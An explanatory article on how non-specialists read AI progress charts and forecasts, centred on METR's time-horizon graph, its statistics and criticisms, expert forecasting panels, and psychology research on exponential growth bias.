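# How non-specialists interpret AI capability trends and forecasts

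## Charts, extrapolations and forecasts of AI progress

Public discussion of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) relies heavily on test scores, charts with rising lines, and dates by which machines may match people. AI companies, testing organisations and forecasters produce most of these numbers. Most of the people who read them are non-specialists, meaning people who do not research, build or forecast AI professionally. Non-specialists include most journalists, officials and investors as well as the wider public. They may be highly educated and may use AI every day.

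How non-specialists interpret AI progress matters because they vote, choose careers, invest savings and write laws. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that officials setting national policy and investors allocating capital now have to anticipate where AI is heading. They also note that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and act differently because they weigh security risks and innovation differently. An odd decision is therefore not in itself evidence that someone misread a chart.

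### Measurement, extrapolation, forecast

Measurements, extrapolations and forecasts of AI progress often look alike in news stories. A measurement describes AI systems that already exist. An extrapolation extends past measurements into the future, assuming that the trend continues. A forecast gives a probability, which the forecaster reaches by weighing reasons, including reasons why the trend might change.

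METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurement of AI progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a system is expected to complete successfully half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in November 2025, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an error range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate covers one model on one collection of mostly software tasks and does not predict how next year's models will perform.

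In the same note, METR extrapolates from the long-run trend, in which time horizons doubled every six to seven months. If that continued, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. METR gives no probability for that date. If the trend changed before then, the date would be wrong, but the measurements behind it would still be valid.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions to AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with proven records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost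 of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert also estimated that, if this happens, there is a 25% chance it will happen by the end of 2039, a 50% chance by the end of 2050 and a 75% chance by the end of 2065.

Other forecasters name much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group revised its view after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate,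 and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The gap between 2027 and 2050 reflects some real disagreement but also different targets, since automating AI research is a narrower task than outperforming professionals in every desk job.

A single sentence can combine a measurement, an extrapolation and a forecast. When METR's graph came out in March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that the plot, "when projected forward, appears to get us to 'AGI' by 2028". His sentence extends a trend in measured performance on software tasks to a forecast about general intelligence, which the graph does not plot. Todd hedged with "appears" and put AGI in quotation marks, but people repeating the claim could easily drop both.

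### The arithmetic

People tend to underestimate where exponential growth leads, a tendency known as exponential growth bias. For example, if a system can handle one-hour tasks and that length doubles every six months (the doubling time), the system will handle 16-hour tasks after two years and 1,024-hour tasks after five. If the length instead grew by one hour every six months, it would reach only 5 hours after two years and 11 hours after five.

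Modest changes in the doubling time shift forecast dates considerably. In January 2026, METR (2026) refitted its trend on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for the period since 2023. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon to one working month takes a little over five doublings, or about two years and nine months at the slower rate and one year and ten months at the faster. Counted from the model's release, both periods end well before 2030, because horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after METR's original paper, doubling about every three and a half months.

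On an ordinary axis, a series such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 stays near the bottom and then rises steeply. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 8 to 16, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. Chart-makers have good reason to use it, because the early AI models had horizons of seconds and would all lie flat along the bottom of an ordinary axis. But a logarithmic scale also makes large differences look small. The error range for Opus 4.5 extends three hours below the estimate and more than fifteen hours above it. The part above the estimate is five times as long as the part below it on an ordinary axis, but only about one and a half times as long on a logarithmic one.

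That error range is a confidence interval, which shows how uncertain an estimate is, given the data and the method. If a system passes 5 of 10 tasks, the best estimate of its success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19% to 81%. With 50 passes in 100, it narrows to about 40% to 60%. METR computes its intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples from its own results and redoing the calculation for each one. This accounts for chance in which tasks were included in the test, but not for every error in the human completion times used to measure task length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked those times and found that allowing for uncertainty in them widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling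 time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the slope of the trend is more trustworthy than the horizon estimated for any one model.

The mode and median of a forecast can fall in different years. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 25% chance of happening in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spread the remaining 50% evenly over the following twenty years. The mode, the most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is the end of 2030. A headline could correctly report either year, but the forecast would still give a 50% chance that the event happens after 2030.

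The most common answer to a survey question can also jump when opinion has barely moved. LEAP asked its panel to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8, but their average expected level rose only from 7.50 to 7.89.

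Conditions attached to a forecast matter as much as the choice of average. LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. The chance reaches 50% around the late 2050s, but this estimate is rough because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

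### From test to belief

A laboratory test result passes through several stages before it informs a non-specialist's opinion, and different information is lost at each stage. METR's graph is a convenient example because METR has documented its own part of this process in detail.

METR measures time horizons mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems that are self-contained and that a program can grade. This mostly excludes work that depends on colleagues or on judgement that no program can score. The choice of tasks can have a large effect. When METR applied the same method to visual computer use, it found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* pointed out that in the original 2025 paper no model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and argued that this should have been the headline. Those models are long out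 of date, but the objection to the task selection still applies. METR's November 2026 update included more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year.

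METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes scoring each system on six runs of each task, with human reviewers checking suspicious runs for cheating. The average success rate hides how uneven the results are. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler calculated that including the failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

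METR then fits a curve for each model, relating its chance of success to the time a task takes a human, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A second fit draws the trend in these lengths across models by release date. The resulting chart can make unequal gains look equal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving the 50% point from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and take up the same height on the chart.

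Whoever publishes a chart has to choose its axis, headline figure and warnings. Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, but a cropped screenshot omits it. The title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", but only the first half makes an exciting post.

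The limits of a chart disappear most visibly in the captions that other people write. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that none of the social media posts he had seen in 2025 considered that a graph of software tasks might not generalise to the rest of cognition. Figures can also change in retelling. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, described METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months. METR's long-run figure was six to seven months, though four is close to its later estimate for the years since 2023.

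Readers fill in whatever a chart's caption leaves out, such as the kind of task, how reliably the AI completes it, and how closely it resembles their own job. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes METR's own Sydney Von Arx as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph". Readers can also make the opposite mistake, such as dismissing the whole trend because a chatbot once failed at a simple request.

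### A short history

These charts descend from one that Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, drew in 1965 to show the number of components on a computer chip over a few years. He saw a doubling every year and extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975, the year he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Moore's law was about chips, not what computers would be able to do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar chart to predict that too. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plotted how much computation $1,000 buys and marked the estimated capacity of insect, mouse and human brains on the same axis. Readers could see where the curve crossed the human line, but the idea that this much hardware would yield a human-like mind was an assumption that none of the plotted data tested.

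Surveys of AI researchers collect predicted dates instead of extrapolating a curve. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the survey one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. METR's task-length graph of March 2025 returned to plotting a curve, but its vertical axis shows AI performance, whereas Moore and Kurzweil plotted hardware.

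### How researchers study interpretation

Opinion surveys, the most common method, can establish what a population believes and how its views differ from those of experts. In LEAP, for example, the median member of the public expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2037, compared with 2030 for the median expert. Surveys of this kind can't show whether people had misread a chart, had never seen one, or were guessing. Question framing also affects the answers, shifting AI timeline estimates by 10 to 15 years according to Sarma and colleagues. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had taken an active part in earlier studies, and reweighting it to match the US population only partly corrects for this.

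Researchers run survey experiments to learn about causes. They might show a randomly chosen half of the respondents a trend on an ordinary axis and the other half the same trend on a logarithmic one. Any difference in the answers beyond what chance would produce then comes from the axis. But respondents typically see the chart once, without commentary, and answer minutes later, so the result may be weak evidence about beliefs people form over months of news.

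Incentivised prediction tasks show participants the beginning of a growing series and pay them more for predicting accurately how it continues. This discourages careless or merely expressive answers. The design works best when the answer is known or will be known soon. It is harder to use for AGI forecasts, because participants might have to wait decades to be paid.

Researchers use content analysis to study what news stories contain. Coders apply fixed rules to a sample of stories and count, for example, how many mention an error range or name the kind of task. Finding out what readers took from the stories requires a separate study.

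Finally, researchers can score old forecasts against events. A common rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who said 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. Such scores measure accuracy over a few years on questions with clear answers, so they don't show whether the same people can accurately forecast dates decades away.

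Early evidence about an AI forecast can arrive soon after it is made. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. A month after making forecasts in January 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

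## The METR time-horizon graph and its common misreadings

METR's graph plots each AI model's time horizon against its release date. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data in October 2026, write that the graph has convinced many people that AI is advancing exponentially. They presume that it has encouraged investors, and say that it also helped build support for slowing AI down, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Each time horizon combines timings of people, test results for AI and a statistical fit, although the vertical axis looks self-explanatory because it is in minutes and hours.

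### How METR builds the graph

METR starts with a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon, used two collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and added 66 shorter tasks. The enlarged set METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks. The easiest amount to looking up a fact, while others involve writing a function or training a classifier. The longest take a person more than eight hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or failure.

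METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them doing the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. About four people typically attempt each task. METR combines the times of those who succeed using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

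AI models attempt the same tasks while set up as agents, meaning that software around the model lets it run commands, read the results and continue for many steps. METR records whether each run succeeds. The time the AI takes is not part of the calculation.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success p to the task's human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

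Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. Suppose h is 5 hours and b is 0.6. For a 1-hour task, log₂ 5 − log₂ 1 is about 2.32. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.39, so p is about 80%. For a 10-hour task, the difference between the logarithms is −1, so p is about 35%. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, in this case about 0.55.

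| Human time for the task | Chance of success, 5-hour horizon | Chance of success, 10-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 10 hours | 35% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 14% | 23% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. For the model with the 5-hour horizon, it is about one hour.

METR uses release dates only to plot the horizons it has already estimated and to fit the trend line, so the method does not build in exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the analysis but do not dispute the growth.

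### What the hours mean

In January 2026, nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors wrote a note for METR about how people misuse the results. The author still believed the core findings but thought many people overstated their precision or drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours. When AI agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go instead of revising it. METR would also count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one, because different people could easily solve them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who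 knows what has already been tried.

The curve uses only the result at the end of each run, but readers may also mistake it for a measure of stamina, as if a model worked well for five hours and then started making mistakes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examined METR's individual runs and concluded that they show how the risk of failure changes during a task only under a strong assumption, roughly that the first hour of a ten-hour task is like a one-hour task. The assumption failed in a controlled test, though that test covered only two models and one simple family of tasks.

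Time-horizon estimates are much less precise than they look. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from roughly 2 to 20 hours, and the note's author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimate of about 12 hours and, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out, an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model's ability precisely, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones in the set. METR's David Rein said people should take the phrase "extremely noisy" literally. Comparisons between models are a little more reliable because the models' results are correlated, but the January note still advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

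A horizon measured on software tasks does not apply to all work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adapted the method to other benchmarks, including science questions, maths contests, self-driving and computer use. In July 2025, the software and reasoning tests gave horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were far shorter, and the January note gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR warns that the individual results are noisy, but together they suggest similar exponential trends at very different levels. The graph is therefore some evidence that AI is improving at other kinds of work, but it does not show how good AI already is at them.

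A model with a five-hour horizon still fails some shorter tasks, so people can't safely hand over everything that takes less than five hours. The model in the table fails one in five 1-hour tasks. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, particularly where reliability is critical and errors are hard to detect. If the example curve held that far, the model would reach 98% only on tasks of about three minutes. METR also suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor who doesn't know the project. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

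A doubled horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. In the worked example, going from a 5-hour to a 10-hour horizon raises the chance of success by at most 15 percentage points for a task of any length. Even a large drop in failures may save less labour than it seems to. METR's author argues that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. To calculate how much AI speeds up research, someone would need much richer data, such as screen recordings, that show how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves.

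### Technical criticisms and METR's replies

People who read the graph correctly can still object to how METR produces it, and many of their objections concern the tasks. METR agrees that the tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and its follow-up research found that AI performance dropped substantially when it judged results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. OpenAI found that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of freelance software jobs, did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer needs. METR has not explained this result. Benchmark developers also mostly write tasks that current models fail but might solve within a year or two, which could bias the selection even if each task is fair.

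AI companies can also train their models on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its models' horizons by training them on cybersecurity contests, because the original set had only 14 tasks in the few-hour range that mattered most at the time. Only six tasks took between two and four hours, and most were contests of this kind, so the post's author suspected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed them all. METR has since more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours, to 31. A handful of contests now affects the results less, but companies can still train models on anything that a program can grade, and METR's author concedes that it is hard to write gradable tasks more realistic than the companies' own.

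METR has the least human timing data for the long tasks that matter most for new models. It timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR argues that its tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grew with task length would barely change the doubling time. This fits with ErnestScribbler's finding that changes in the human times hardly affected the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, it would underestimate how long those tasks take a typical expert, and the doubling time could change. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised a related concern that consistent errors in the estimates for long tasks could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025. The trend since 2019 is therefore better supported than any recent change in its pace.

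Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called 50% a low bar and complained that there were no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. METR agrees that its data cannot support such figures. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. But the 80% horizon isn't an independent check, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two fitted numbers per model. As a result, a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

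A statistical critique, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and the hard ones lower average success more than the easy ones raise it. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task. If half of all one-hour tasks had five times better odds of success and half had five times worse, the success rates would be about 95% and 44%, averaging 70%. The model's real 80% horizon would then be less than an hour. But Nguyen and Fithian treat METR's curve as an estimate of average success over all tasks of a given length, which should already include the hard ones, so it is not clear that the correction should be so large. Even on the critique's own figures, the correction would move forecast dates by no more than about a year, because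 it lowers every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

The choice of curve also affects the results. METR (2026) reported a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that discourages extreme estimates. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tried a flexible curve instead, which better predicted success on data they had held back from the fitting. It departed from METR's assumption mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. The reanalysis therefore changes the results more for models such as GPT-4, which has a horizon of 4 minutes, than for current ones.

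The METR author still stands by the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the decision to extrapolate it, and considers both more important than any particular model's horizon. METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a trend that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and because small differences in early data would lead to very different predicted ceilings.

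The trend's future is much less certain. According to the January note, there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since an AGI would have no limit on the length of task it could do. But there is little data on how quickly that would happen. In the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, changing this assumption alone can move the arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

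### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published new results for publicly available models, focusing on abilities that could speed up AI research. They had added much longer tasks and open-ended ones that call for judgement. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relayed a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The headline rightly specifies human work but omits the success rate and the kind of task.

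The new values fit the earlier ones reasonably well. The horizon rose from just under five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 40 hours in roughly a year, which is three doublings at about four months each. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between. Two more doublings would bring the horizon close to the working month that METR had extrapolated for 2030. That would happen in mid-2027 at the recent pace, and around the start of 2028 even at the long-run pace.

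Progress is harder to measure on tasks that need judgement. The models failed to design evaluations that METR's staff considered useful and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. One likely reason is that much of the progress in coding and maths came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results that can be checked. This method is harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A horizon of one week therefore does not show that AI can do a week of a scientist's job, much of which is deciding what to work on.

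### Extrapolated horizons and work inside AI companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with data on the work its employees give to AI agents. The company estimated that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results depended heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model for its users).

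These rates look poor beside a horizon of a working week and beside OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which announced an automated "research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Both reports can be correct, since an AI system can complete some tasks that take people several days and still fail half of those that take them an afternoon.

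The technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the OpenAI data and figures that Google released with its model Gemini 4 Argon to argue that METR's graph and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading. Naam compared 80% horizons. For the METR side, he converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, into time horizons. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most advanced models on September 1, the converted horizon was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

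Naam also found the gap widening. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's graph would predict, and much more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

A good part of the gap comes from comparing different things. The METR horizons in the comparison were estimated from ECI scores, not measured by METR, so any error in the conversion affects the ratios. The ratio for OpenAI also rises from 33 to 133 when Naam compares the most advanced models instead of matched ones. Only the ratio of 33 compares a model's estimated test performance with the same model's performance at work. Naam had little data from Anthropic, and he lists as one objection to his argument that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

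The tasks also differ. METR's are self-contained, and a program checks whether the AI has succeeded. OpenAI's come from employees in the middle of larger projects, who may have left half of the requirements unstated. The human completion times are probably not equivalent either. METR times people who are new to a project, and says this likely overstates how long the work takes an expert. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, the same work would count as a shorter task at OpenAI than at METR, and the AI's horizon would be shorter too.

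An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Another objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of the requests given to the model with the 5-hour horizon were impossible or hopelessly unclear, its 50% horizon would fall by a third, to 3.3 hours, and its 80% horizon would fall from one hour to 12 minutes. The 15% is hypothetical, but it shows that a small share of such requests among OpenAI's could account for much of a very large ratio.

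Growth is the more serious part of Naam's challenge, because METR stands by its trend more firmly than by its levels. But OpenAI's figures on growth are mixed. If the slope b is 0.6, as in the worked example, an increase from 23% to 46% on tasks of fixed length corresponds to about 1.7 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months. That is close to METR's recent rate, although the result depends on the assumed slope. So the agents may have improved quickly on tasks they complete about half the time, while the length of task they complete reliably grew slowly. The mix of tasks may also have changed. OpenAI reported in September that agents were taking on increasingly complex work, and a success rate can stay flat if people give better agents harder tasks.

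Naam's comparison is good evidence against treating the time horizon as the length of job that a company can give an AI and expect it to finish. METR had also rejected that reading, but Naam's ratios give a rough idea of how large the error can be. They do not show that METR's measurements of its own tasks are wrong. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

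### A forecast that proved too low

Forecasts based on the graph can be too low, even though these warnings might suggest the opposite error. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made such a forecast on January 14, 2026, when Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

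Five weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March, Cotra did not take that number literally, because the test set had few long tasks and many of their human completion times were guesses. Cotra found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and raised the estimated time horizon for the end of 2026 to more than 100 hours.

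The working-week time horizon reported in November is at the top of Cotra's January range and well short of 100 hours. The January forecast was therefore too low, and the revision looks too high so far, although the revision covered software tasks like those in METR's old set and the new set is broader. This doesn't contradict Naam's point about work inside companies, because Cotra was predicting results on METR's kind of task. Those results rose faster than the long-run trend implied.

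Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning as it reaches several weeks. One person has to debug a program from start to finish, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long software project into parts and work on them simultaneously. If long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks splitting up projects probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. A METR colleague has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead. METR's January note raises a similar problem. Most human tasks that last for months require collaboration, and none of METR's tasks at the time involved any back-and-forth with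 a person, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

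## How people extrapolate growth curves

To predict from METR's graph what AI will be able to do in two years, people have to extend the trend, with a formula or by eye. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 5 hours, and a year ago the best had 1.5 hours. Someone who expects the horizon to grow by the same amount each year will add 3.5 hours a year and predict 12 hours in two years. Someone who expects it to keep multiplying at the same rate will see that it more than tripled in a year, doubling about every seven months, and predict 54 hours. If the doubling time shortened to four months, close to METR's recent estimates, the horizon would reach 320 hours.

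| Growth from a 5-hour horizon | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 3.5 hours a year | 8.5 hours | 12 hours | 15.5 hours |
| Doubles every 7 months | 16 hours | 54 hours | 177 hours |
| Doubles every 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |

The first two rows both fit the two measurements, so a reader needs earlier data to choose between them. Exponential growth bias makes people more likely to choose the first row, whatever the earlier data show. The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, uses their wording. To measure the bias, researchers usually give people a starting value and a growth rate, or the first few numbers of a series. They ask for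 a guess without a calculator and compare it with the correct value.

### The experiments on numbers and money

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria ran the founding experiments in 1975. They asked people to continue exponential series by intuition, such as an index of rising pollution, shown as either numbers or graphs. A typical series in this research runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.72 times the one before, so the tenth is 22,026. Wagenaar and Sagaria reported that it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

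Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarised the error in a formula. If a series follows y = e^(bx), each step multiplies it by e^b. The 1975 participants had continued their series as if each step multiplied it by αe^(βb), where α was 1 or slightly more and β was typically below 0.2. In the series above, b is 1. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the perceived multiplier is 1.22 instead of 2.72, so five more steps lead from 148 to only about 400. Adding the last increase of 93 five times would give 613, which is closer to the correct value. Showing people more of the series did not improve their answers, as the paper's title indicates.

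The formula fits the guesses but does not show how people arrived at them. Jones (1977), in *Polynomial perception of exponential growth*, proposed that people perceive exponential growth as polynomial, with steps that get bigger but not in proportion to the total. In the example, the steps grow by 9, then 22, then 58. A person who made each new step 58 larger than the last would understand that growth is speeding up but would reach only 1,483, which is too low by a factor of 15. People who agree that AI progress is accelerating can therefore still underestimate it.

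People extrapolate exponential growth more accurately when it is presented as a decreasing series, for example as land per person instead of people per square mile. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that this considerably reduced the error for both numbers and graphs. About a quarter of the participants who saw the decreasing series as numbers answered correctly.

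People make the same mistake about economic growth. Econlib (2009), an economics website, discussed a study in which people were asked how much national income would rise in 25 years at 5% a year. The answer is 239%, while multiplying 25 by 5, which ignores compounding, gives 125%. About 90% of people underestimated such growth, though experts did somewhat better.

Stango and Zinman used a national survey that asked Americans about a hypothetical loan to buy $1,000 of furniture, repaid in 12 monthly instalments. Respondents said how much they would expect to repay in total and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off part of the debt every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Almost everyone underestimated the rate. Households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved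 less, even after Stango and Zinman allowed for many other differences. This is a correlation, but it links an error seen in the laboratory to financial decisions that cost households money.

### The COVID-19 experiments

The pandemic let psychologists test the bias on a curve that many people were following in the news. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7% on average. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their curve was too flat. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than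 liberals did.

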